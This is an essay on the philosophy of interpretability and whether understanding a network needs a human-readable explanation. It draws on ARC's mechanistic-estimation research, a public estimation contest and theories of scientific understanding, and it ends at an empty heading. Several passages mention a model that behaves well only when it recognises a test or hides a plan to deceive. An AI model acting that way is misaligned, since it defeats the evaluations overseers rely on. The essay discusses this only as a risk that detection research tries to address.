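# Does Understanding a Neural Network Require That a Human Can Follow the Explanation?

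## The question and the background it needs

Researchers in AI interpretability try to explain why artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, produce the outputs they do. Most of them assume that a person will read the explanation. But suppose the explanation of a large network is written in a formal language, is about as long as the network's list of parameters, and can't be followed by any human. A computer program has checked it against the network, found it correct, and used it to calculate how often the network fails, say four times in a million uses. The engineers then have a correct explanation and a useful failure rate, but does anyone understand the network?

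Nobody has such an account of a large network yet. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for one. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical essay by a former ARC researcher, an ARC staff member hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. ARC's director writes in *Returning to ARC* that, for now, the only way to learn how often a leading model solves some class of mathematics problems is to run it on those problems and count how many it solves.

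### A calculation nobody wrote

A neural network is a long calculation. It starts with numbers that encode the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. At each step, the network multiplies the current numbers by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sums. The final numbers encode the answer. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest probably have trillions.

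Engineers choose the layout of this calculation but not the weights, which start out as random numbers. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

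A neural network can learn surprising methods that no programmer wrote. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how one of them adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly, and combines them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, so asking a model how it works can't replace examining its computation.

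Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect it with what philosophers of biology call a mechanism, a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of a successful explanation. An image model called CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why it outweighs the apple. Researchers who examined the network's internals found neurons (single units of the calculation) that respond to both pictures and text. This finding explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict similar mistakes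 with other labels.

The explanation in the CLIP case fits into a sentence, and a person uses it. Much of the field assumes that explanations will be used by people. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) repeats an established definition of interpretability as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". Barez and colleagues call mechanistic methods largely human-centric because they aim at results that humans can interpret and reason about. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the mechanistic approach draws on a belief that networks have a human-understandable mechanistic description, though its practitioners share no formal definition of such a description. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this belief as an explicit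 conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise beyond their training examples. They argue that the project of mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

It seems too quick to settle the test case by defining an interpretation as something that must have a human reader. Under that definition, the unreadable account is not an interpretation and nobody has understood anything. Yet the account is correct, and it supports a prediction about the network's behaviour, which is a large part of what people wanted from a readable one. We need an argument to decide whether the missing reader matters, and for what.

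The engineers did not understand the network just because they had every number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an odd situation in which researchers can inspect any intermediate value in the calculation, change it at will and repeat the experiment exactly, but still cannot say how the network does what it does. A biologist in the same position would know every reaction in every cell of a body. So complete and correct information is not enough for understanding, at least when it comes in the form of weights. The account in the test case therefore has to offer more than a second copy of the weights. It does, because the program can deduce a failure rate from it that one could otherwise get only by running the network many times.

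### Why a person might not be able to read it

The most obvious obstacle to following an explanation is its length. A person reading one number a second, day and night, would need almost 32,000 years to read a trillion numbers. Even if every line of a long explanation were arithmetic a child could do, a reader could never hold enough lines in mind for them to explain anything. Much shorter explanations are already hard to follow. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to make sense of the circuits (groups of connected parts that together produce an output) behind a single prompt of a few dozen words, and those circuits captured only a fraction of the computation.

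An account can also be entangled, so that no piece of it means much by itself. Networks in their raw form are like this. Williams and colleagues explain that many researchers suspect a network represents more features than a layer has neurons. (A feature is, roughly, something the network has learned to detect, such as a vertical edge or a positive sentiment.) This is possible if each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many patterns. Suppose one neuron is active both for the colour blue and for court judgments. It is then false to say that the neuron detects blue. A correct description has to include the other neurons that distinguish the two cases, and each of those has to be described in the same way. An account written in these terms might be fairly short and still be too hard for a reader to follow.

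An explanation may also use concepts that people lack. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, which need not have a natural human description. A chess network, for example, might consistently sort positions into two groups, with clear effects on its moves, even though grandmasters can find nothing that the positions in either group have in common. A player could memorise which group each of ten thousand positions belongs to and still not know what distinguishes the groups. Barez and colleagues consider such concepts underexplored because most researchers study the ones that humans readily understand.

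These difficulties call for different help. A good summary, or dividing the work among many readers, might deal with length. A better choice of units might undo entanglement, which is a large part of why researchers look for features. A reader who lacks a concept would have to learn it, if possible. The account in the test case is long by stipulation, but it could also be entangled and depend on concepts the reader lacks.

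### Explaining and understanding

The test case requires a distinction between explanation and understanding, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, distinguish them by how many things each relates. Explanation relates a theory to the phenomenon it explains, so one can say that a theory explains the tides without mentioning anybody. Understanding also involves a third thing, the someone who understands the tides by means of the theory. In this sense an explanation is a body of information, and understanding is a state or an ability of whoever has it. The test case supplies the account and the network but doesn't specify who understands the network. It might be the engineers, the program, the engineers and the program together, or nobody.

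The network is also distinct from the account of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, and its vehicle, which is whatever represents that thing. With a map of Midtown Manhattan, the streets are the object and the map is the vehicle. One can study the map's colours and typefaces for their own sake, but people rarely use maps that way. The unreadable account is also a vehicle, so an expert in its formal language might know everything about the notation without having learned anything about the network.

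Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of understanding. Understanding why concerns one particular fact, such as why the tumble dryer will not start (someone unplugged it) or why CLIP called the apple a phone. Objectual understanding concerns a whole subject or system with many related parts, such as the American Civil War or CLIP itself. A person can have some of the first with very little of the second. In the test case, then, "does anyone understand the network?" is at least two questions. The failure rate is a single fact, and someone can know it without understanding why it is four in a million rather than forty. Someone who did understand why could still know almost nothing about what else the network does.

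Finally, understanding a network differs from using one to understand the world. A doctor who asks why a diagnostic network flagged a scan may care only about the patient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set such questions aside and ask for explanations of the networks themselves. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the mechanisms researchers find in a model can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that researchers need evidence from outside interpretability to establish what those mechanisms reveal about it.

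Prediction can improve while understanding declines, as a case from neuroscience shows. Scientists relied for almost thirty years on a simple formula to let people steer a robotic arm with signals from the brain's motor cortex. The formula relates a cell's firing to the direction of the intended movement. Researchers now think some of its assumptions are false, but anyone could see what it implied about the brain. Artificial neural networks predict the activity of brain cells far more accurately, but Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that scientists understand the brain less well through them. Her argument is about understanding the brain, whereas the test case is only about understanding the network, and an account of the network could be complete without teaching anybody anything about brains, diseases or chess.

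### Hempel's dismissal, and why philosophers came back

Carl Hempel's theory, which dominated the philosophy of explanation until the 1970s, makes it unimportant who understands an explanation. In this theory, to explain an event is to deduce it from at least one general law and the relevant circumstances. For example, we can deduce that a metal bar will rust from the moisture in the air, the makeup of the bar and a law that connects the two with rust. Whether the deduction is valid doesn't depend on who reads it. Words like "comprehensible", Hempel wrote in 1965, "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic", since they refer to the psychological and pragmatic side of explanation. Philosophers in his tradition concluded that understanding is a psychological by-product of science, of no concern to a theory of explanation.

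He had a decent reason, since what people called understanding in his day was mostly a feeling, and bad explanations produce that feeling very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conspiracy theories and the work of the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong.

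Hempel did allow one sense in which an explanation gives understanding: the deduction shows that the event was to be expected. By that standard, the test case seems almost settled. The program has deduced the failure rate from the account, so the rate was to be expected, and the engineers' bafflement doesn't count against the explanation. A strict follower of Hempel might still ask which general law the account contains. But de Regt and colleagues notice an ambiguity. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim wrote in 1948 of "exhibiting" the phenomenon as a case of a general regularity, and it is unclear whether the understanding lies in the logical relation itself or in the ability to exhibit it. The difference hardly matters while a person can follow the deduction. In the test case, the relation holds but only a machine can exhibit it, so one has to choose between the two readings.

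Michael Scriven objected in 1962 that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, since teachers test for both in examinations. Knowledge also has a psychological ingredient, belief, yet few people infer that knowledge is a matter of taste. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that a theory of explanation ought to say what kind of understanding explanations provide and how. But he wanted to keep Hempel's objectivity, and he and several of his successors looked for understanding in the merits of the explanation, such as how many phenomena it unifies or how well it traces causes. De Regt and colleagues complain that understanding then follows automatically from having a good explanation. In the test case, the engineers would understand their network as soon as the file was on their disk, which is hard to believe.

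Philosophers returned to the subject of understanding from the 1990s on. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1994 that people want explanations because they want to understand, so a theory of explanation that leaves out understanding misses the purpose of explanation. Catherine Elgin argued that some of the greatest achievements of science and art make sense only as attempts at understanding, and Linda Zagzebski thought that epistemologists had become one-sided by attending only to knowledge. In philosophy of science the turn came in 2004, when Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. When Khalifa, Lawler and Shech wrote their introduction to *Scientific Understanding and Representation*, most books on scientific understanding were less than ten years old.

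De Regt's separation removes Hempel's main reason for ignoring the topic. It also means that the engineers' lack of an "aha" when they read their account does not show that they fail to understand the network. But they also cannot follow a page of the account. Whether that is a failure to understand the network depends on what understanding consists in, and Kareem Khalifa, de Regt and Stephen Grimm disagree about that.

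## Explanations written for machines, not people

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, argues that the usual requirement that humans can understand an explanation makes explaining networks much harder. Many explanations may have no form that a person could follow. If researchers can't find explanations even without this requirement, he thinks interpretability in general is in trouble.

Dropping the requirement that people can follow an explanation also changes how researchers can search for one. As long as people judge explanations, somebody has to read each candidate. If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scored candidates against it, explaining would become a search problem. Computers already solve enormous search problems, since training is a search for weights that produce few errors. Christiano gives the example of a language model with 175 billion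 parameters that tends to use the words "happy" and "smile" together. If an explanation of this tendency needs no more than 175 billion parameters, the search for it could run alongside the model's training.

Explanations can be larger than that. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining some regularity in the game might involve one particular arrangement of 250 cells. Christiano replied that such an arrangement only matters if it keeps turning up by chance, so a search that uses as much computing as the game itself should find it too. He called the general claim plausible but said he had no strong argument for it and no compelling counterexample. He also acknowledged that his goal could be harder than the usual one in another way, because an explanation that satisfies a person's intuition might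 still fail the formal definition.

In 2025 his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), committed itself to explanations that people can't read. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's goal as "a non-human understanding". ARC expects networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for a person to understand fully, so the explanation would be in a formal language and could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and work out what the network will do. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research aims for.

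This is almost exactly the test case, except that ARC assumes the word "understanding" applies, though its plan doesn't depend on the word. The plan needs accurate estimates, above all of the probability that a model does something catastrophic. A second program, the detector, would label each output as catastrophic or not (who decides what counts is a separate problem), and developers would train the model to produce fewer outputs labelled catastrophic. But if catastrophes are very rare, nobody can measure their frequency by running the model and counting.

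ARC gives the example of a detector that raises the alarm only when three conditions hold together, each of which holds for one input in a million. Suppose someone has worked out from the internals of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, so that one of them holding makes the others no more likely. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting alarms would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can get a rough estimate from about three million runs, by measuring each condition separately with about a million runs and multiplying the results.

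The estimate depends almost entirely on the claim that the conditions are independent. If the third condition held whenever the first two did, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. Three million runs would almost certainly show no alarm in either case, so measurement can't establish independence, and the explanation has to provide it.

### The matching sampling principle

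ARC claims that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

An architecture is the layout of the calculation before anyone fills in the weights. Under the principle, each architecture should have one estimator, a program that stays the same for every network with that layout. Each network should also have its own explanation, whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Because the estimator is fixed before the network is chosen, nobody can tailor it to that network, and whatever is special about the network has to go into the explanation.

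The limits on time and error both come from sampling. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output (a measure of how much it differs from one input to the next) divided by N. ARC sets a tolerance ε and lets N be 1/ε². The estimator may take about as long as N runs, and its squared error may be at most ε² times the variance. With ε at 0.01, for example, it may take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as their average.

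In the test case, estimating a failure rate of four in a million to within about 10 percent by sampling takes some 25 million runs, enough to see about a hundred failures. The principle guarantees only an equally good estimate in about the same time. ARC hopes for much more in practice. It expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network, including those with no pattern to exploit, will far outperform sampling on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure.

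ARC's case that an explanation can compete with samples rests on the premise that when the gap between an estimate and the true figure is too large to be luck, there is a reason for it. In its example, a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A crude estimate is that it outputs 1 half of the time, but the true figure is 49 percent, a gap that would show up in about 10,000 samples. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to state that the other ninety bits do nothing, and the estimator can run through the 1,024 cases itself.

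The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word for which ARC has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, while sampling infers it from the outputs on sampled inputs. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is practically 0. It counts the hundred 1s but leaves its estimate for every other input unchanged, because nothing in the explanation connects those inputs with the hundred.

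This looks perverse, since the network probably does output 1 nearly everywhere. ARC's answer is that if it does, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should reach the right answer only through that explanation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer states the rule as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have. The worry is deception, because a capable model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass any number of tests. Winer adds that an estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine, provided that it draws no conclusion about the rest. He warns that readers won't come away with a complete sense of the concept.

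ARC points out a loophole in the principle as described so far. The explanation could be a single number, the correct average, which the estimator would just repeat. This would meet the limits on length, time and error without explaining anything. ARC's remedy is to give the network an additional input, the context, and require the estimator to give the average output for a random context. With a language model, the context might be the opening of a conversation, and the estimator would have to estimate how often the reply goes wrong after that opening. A context of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for an explanation with a trillion parameters to list the answers, so it has to contain something from which the answers follow. However, the remedy concerns average accuracy over contexts, so an explanation could pass and still be badly wrong about a few contexts that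 matter.

An explanation is no use to an engineer if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining program runs alongside training, records structure as training creates it, and takes about as long as training. Winer gives a reason for not waiting until the network is finished. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, no analysis of the finished weights would help.

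### What "verified" can mean

What the program's check is worth in the test case depends on whether the account is a proof or a mechanistic estimate.

If a program has checked every step of a proof that the network fails at most four times in a million on a stated distribution of inputs, no later discovery about the network can make that bound false. Work on "compact proofs" seeks guarantees of this kind for small networks. A mechanistic estimate is weaker than a proof because it relies on unproved assumptions. It typically treats quantities as independent when no connection between them is known, and someone may find a connection later.

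Winer mentions twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in fourteen is prime. If whether a number is prime is independent of whether the number two above it is prime, then about one number in two hundred should begin a twin pair. The proportion falls so slowly for larger numbers that the expected count of pairs grows without limit. Mathematicians find this sort of argument convincing, but it's not a proof, and it can go wrong. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3. The calculation has no arithmetic error, but it leaves out the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

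ARC accepts that such arguments sometimes fail, but believes that whenever one does, a more sophisticated argument explains why. It calls this the no-coincidence principle.

A program can verify a mechanistic estimate only in a limited sense. It can confirm that the number follows from the account by the estimator's rules, and it can compare many estimates with measured frequencies and find that they are usually close. Neither check rules out that the account omits a connection.

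ARC doesn't even require the estimator to check that the explanation is true of the network. Suppose a training program tries a huge number of random weight settings and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The average is then unusual through luck and selection, and no structure in the weights explains it. An explaining program with access to the search can record what happened but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to rely on the record. ARC calculates that requiring a check could multiply the running time by the number of weights, which it doesn't expect to be practical. It hopes instead for estimates that are accurate on average over the randomness of training.

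The engineers in the test case are therefore much better off with a proof, because they can trust its bound whatever else they don't understand. With the kind of explanation ARC is working towards, their figure of four in a million depends on independence assumptions scattered through a trillion parameters. Someone who could read the explanation might notice that one of those assumptions looks doubtful. If nobody can read it, another program has to find the doubtful assumption.

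### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's firmest results are about networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of network. The goal is to estimate a given network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

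The method approximates the averages, variances and correlations of each layer's outputs without running the network on any inputs. It starts with the inputs, which are known to be uncorrelated, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. From this and the first layer's weights, it calculates the approximate statistics of the first layer's outputs, then uses those for the second layer, and so on to the end. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order "cumulants", which describe how three or more neurons vary together.

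They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, their best method reaches that accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method also did well on rare events, which are closer to the test case. Using as much computation as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30 percent. An event that rare would almost certainly not occur even once in 5,695 runs.

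These results show that a program can work out how a network behaves without running it, but they don't involve an explanation. Random weights contain no learned structure, so in the terms of the matching sampling principle, the explanation is empty and the estimator works from the weights alone. The other problems ARC has solved have no learned parameters either. For example, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. ARC has not yet shown that anyone can write down what a network has learned in a form that an estimator can use.

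In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and following a network through training is the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. But Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". No account like the one in the test case exists for a large trained network. Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. It would imply that one can estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategic strengths and weaknesses.

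The missing definition of "mechanistic" is also a serious gap, because Christiano's search needs a formal target. ARC spent about a person-year on a possible substitute. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a small margin, but enough that its squared errors, added up over larger and larger computing budgets, have a finite total. Sampling's squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Had the conjecture been true, researchers might have had a computer search for any estimator with a finite total, without needing to define "mechanistic".

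*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The counterexample disproves one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false, but it does not disprove the matching sampling principle. The substitute was also too permissive, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often beat sampling in the required way but are not mechanistic.

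The episode resembles the test case on a smaller scale. The researchers used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to verify that the counterexample was valid. But they also wanted to know whether it revealed a fundamental obstacle or only depended on a loophole in their wording of the conjecture, and they had to understand the argument themselves to find out.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

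In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the random-network methods. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

As in the study by Wu and colleagues, each entry received the weights of a random network and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. In Phase 1 the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and an entry could use 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations on each, enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. AIcrowd scored entries by their squared error, which it reduced by up to half for those that stayed under this limit.

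Sampling did better than ARC had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published methods with a language model's help and found that many of the strongest used the same fixed set of 66,048 inputs, or something close to it.

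One of these entries, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), took its inputs from a construction in coding theory and used the same ones for every network, regardless of the weights. Random inputs bunch up in some directions and leave gaps in others, but these are spread so evenly over a sphere that they give exactly the right average for any polynomial up to degree five. The squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. With more efficient arithmetic as well, the final score was about four times better than sampling's.

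An entry like this lowers the error without explaining anything. The same 66,048 inputs would work for any random network of that size, so the choice of inputs didn't depend on anything about a particular network. Similarly, a polling company that balances its sample by age and region will predict an election more accurately, but it learns no more about why people vote as they do.

Other leading entries did make some use of the network. Several dropped neurons that had stayed inactive in a small trial, which saves computation but infers unseen behaviour from seen behaviour, as Winer's rule forbids. One team used a cumulant-style calculation through the early layers to correct the sampled average at the end, and cut the error by about 18 percent. The same team also built a purely mechanistic estimator, which had 77 percent less error on test networks than ARC's method with third-order cumulants,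 but about eight times the error of the fixed inputs.

Nobody has published an explanation of the entry in first place. AIcrowd had removed two higher-ranked entries whose scores no published technique could explain. According to jamesrahenry, the new leader's error is about a fifth of that of the 66,048 inputs, and a contestant's theorem suggests that no fixed set of that size could do so well. The leader's author may have found a way to exploit facts about each network. The published methods are a small and selective sample. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an earlier version of the survey, mentions a contestant who counted 864 of 1,405 graded entries ahead of his own, nearly all of them undocumented.

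These results count against ARC's expectation, but only moderately. The networks had 32 layers, which is deep enough to be hard for cumulant methods. jamesrahenry found that a basic cumulant method roughly matched plain sampling at that size and did better on networks that were shallower or much wider. AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give these methods a better chance, and closed submissions on 17 October 2026. ARC also offers a separate prize for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem, so it evidently thinks the most accurate entry need not be the most enlightening. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code written by language models.

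### Doubts that an account can be found

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plan. He wrote his objections before ARC published the matching sampling principle, but the most important one applies to any attempt to explain a trained network.

A language model given "Barack" continues with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, which isn't inside the network. Within the network, this is a brute fact copied from the training text, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. An account of the network has to be able to state some of these regularities without explaining them. But if it can do this with any regularity, it can also state that "the model behaves well when asked to" without explaining why, and so could miss a dangerous tendency. Some regularities therefore need an explanation, and Matolcsi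 doesn't know where the boundary is.

ARC hopes for a scoring rule that settles how much of the explanation to devote to each fact, so that nobody has to decide by hand. Defenders of the plan point out that training already does something similar, since a network memorises Obama's name and derives other things from general patterns without anyone specifying which to do. Matolcsi replies that training is easier because it only has to keep what helps the network perform. A scoring rule would have to make sure that the explanation covers a hidden plan to deceive, which doesn't help performance, without wasting space on countless other things that don't help either.

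An ARC researcher who first thought the problem could be avoided now thinks that no realistic safety application can do without a solution, though he still considers it no harder than the rest of the programme. Winer offers part of an answer. He notes that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC is content to learn about the inputs from samples. Only the model's internals need explaining, because training may have optimised the model to fool people, while nature hasn't been optimised to do so. Sampling deals with facts about the inputs, but the association between "Barack" and "Obama" is in the weights, along with whatever might be dangerous, so the problem remains inside the model.

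Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle itself. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments like the one about twin primes, but nobody has created a formal language for them. He thinks doing so would revolutionize mathematics, and ARC's attempts haven't got very far. He says people at ARC usually give the ambitious version of their plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, while he puts the chance much lower.

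If he is right about brute facts, much of even a correct account of a large language model would only record what the model had absorbed from its training text. A person with unlimited time and patience would find no reasons in those parts that the program had missed.

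## Understanding as knowledge of a correct explanation

On the oldest view, understanding why a fact holds is just knowing its correct explanation. Khalifa calls this the received view in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) and argues that philosophers should revise it but not abandon it. Höhl's *Scientific Understanding* (2024) quotes a version on which a person understands why p if and only if, for some q, the person knows that q explains why p. Here p is the fact to be explained, such as a network's failure rate, and q is whatever explains it.

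On the received view, the engineers in the test case seem, at least at first sight, to understand the network. They have a correct explanation on disk, and they know it is correct because a reliable program has checked it. They have no feeling of insight and no skill in handling the explanation, but the view seems to require neither.

### The minimum, and how to rise above it

Khalifa's revision starts from the observation that understanding comes in degrees. In his example, a leading atmospheric physicist called Susan and her first-year student Bill both understand why the sky is blue, but Susan understands it much better. A theory of understanding therefore needs a minimum standard that both meet and a way to rank people who exceed it.

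Understanding why something happens requires at least having a correct explanation of it. In *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022) call this requirement the Explanatory Floor. They consider it close to a platitude, since a person with no correct answer to "Why do apples fall from trees?" does not understand why they fall. The requirement is necessary but not sufficient because, as they note, virtually all philosophers agree that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote.

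One way to understand a fact more than minimally is to know more of its correct explanations. The sky is blue partly because blue light has a short wavelength and air molecules scatter it in all directions, but also because of the mix of colours the sun gives off, the violet light that the upper atmosphere absorbs, and how the human eye works. Khalifa calls the set of all correct explanations of a fact, together with the relations between them, its explanatory nexus. Other things being equal, a person who grasps more of the nexus understands the fact better. The relations matter because two people can know the same causes and still not understand the fact equally well. Suppose faulty wiring made a heater overheat, and the heater started a fire. Someone who thinks the wiring and the heater each contributed separately understands the fire less well than someone who knows that the wiring made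 the heater overheat.

The other way to improve one's understanding is to hold explanations more as a scientist would. According to Khalifa, a person has scientific knowledge of an explanation only if their belief in it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false given how they formed it. That safety must result from considering plausible rival explanations, comparing them using the best available methods and evidence, and believing the winner. A fire investigator who suspected the wiring from the start and looked no further might be right, but her belief would be less like scientific knowledge than that of a colleague who had also tested for petrol.

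Khalifa does not quantify any of this. Höhl lists the ways in which Khalifa thinks a person's grasp of an explanation can come closer to scientific knowledge: how many plausible rival explanations they have considered, how many of those they have compared by scientific standards, how good the methods and evidence were, how safe and accurate the resulting beliefs are, and how many scientific purposes they can use the explanation for.

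Khalifa's theory may not cover the test case, because he limits it to empirical facts and makes no claims about mathematics, and a failure rate over a stated distribution of inputs looks like a mathematical fact about the weights. But Khalifa and colleagues use the example of a pocket calculator, which displays 120 after someone enters 5! because it computes the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If that is a legitimate explanation of a machine's behaviour, so is an account of what a network computes.

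### The checker's word

The formula of the received view has "there is some q" outside the part about knowledge. This position matters because a doctor may know that something explains her patient's fever without knowing what explains it.

The engineers know more than this doctor because they can point to the file that contains the explanation. It is easier to judge whether that is enough in a simpler case. Suppose Susan writes down why the sky is blue and seals the note in an envelope. A boy who hasn't read the note but rightly trusts her knows that the envelope contains the correct explanation. He plainly doesn't understand why the sky is blue, and he is worse off than the pupil who has learned the explanation by rote, since the pupil can at least repeat it.

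Yet the boy satisfies the received view's formula if we substitute "the note in the envelope" for q. He even satisfies a more detailed list of conditions that Khalifa gave in 2012: knowing that the explaining statement is true, knowing that the fact it explains is true, and knowing, of some link between them, that it is the correct one. The boy knows on Susan's authority that the note is true and that the link it describes is correct, whatever that link may be. So the received view is plausible only if knowing that q explains p includes knowing the content of q. The engineers learn from the checking program only that the account is correct, not what is in it.

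Khalifa's own conditions don't settle whether someone must grasp an explanation or only possess it. His minimum condition is ambiguous, because people can possess an explanation in their heads or on a disk. His condition about coverage varies in wording. In the 2017 book, understanding improves as someone *grasps* more of the nexus, while in the 2022 paper it improves with the amount of correct explanatory information in their *possession*. The difference hardly matters for a person who remembers the explanations, but it matters for the engineers. Suppose a tester has no access to the account but has worked out that the network misreads dates written with the day first, and that this causes a tenth of its failures. By the 2022 wording, the engineers understand the failure rate far better than she does, even though she can correctly explain part of why the network fails and they can only hand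 over the file containing the account.

Khalifa and colleagues' answer to this is that gaps in understanding arise when a person has an accurate representation of an explanation without significant cognitive ability, and they require scientific knowledge to close these gaps. The engineers do well on some of Khalifa's measures of such knowledge. If the program checked a proof, their belief that the account is correct is accurate and about as safe as a belief can be. It would be less safe with the kind of estimate that ARC is working towards, since the account might omit a connection. But the engineers have not considered any rival explanations, and checking one account against the network does not count as comparing explanations.

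One could change the test case so that the program generates a million candidate explanations, scores them all and keeps the best. The program would then have compared rival explanations, and the engineers would believe the winner because it scored highest. But they would still be like an official who can't read the language a set of grant proposals is written in and chooses between them by the referees' marks. The official may choose well, and his method may be so good that he could not easily have chosen badly, but he has compared only the marks. The engineers haven't considered the explanations either, because considering an explanation requires knowing what it is.

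This doesn't mean that the engineers ought to check the account themselves. Bill presumably learned most of what he knows about the sky from Susan without repeating any of her experiments, and Khalifa still credits him with some understanding. Bill depends on someone else for the evidence, but he knows what he was told. In the same way, a person who could read the account might rely entirely on the program to check it and still learn why the network fails. The program can check the account for the engineers, but they can't learn what the account says from the verdict alone.

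### Whether knowing the content is enough

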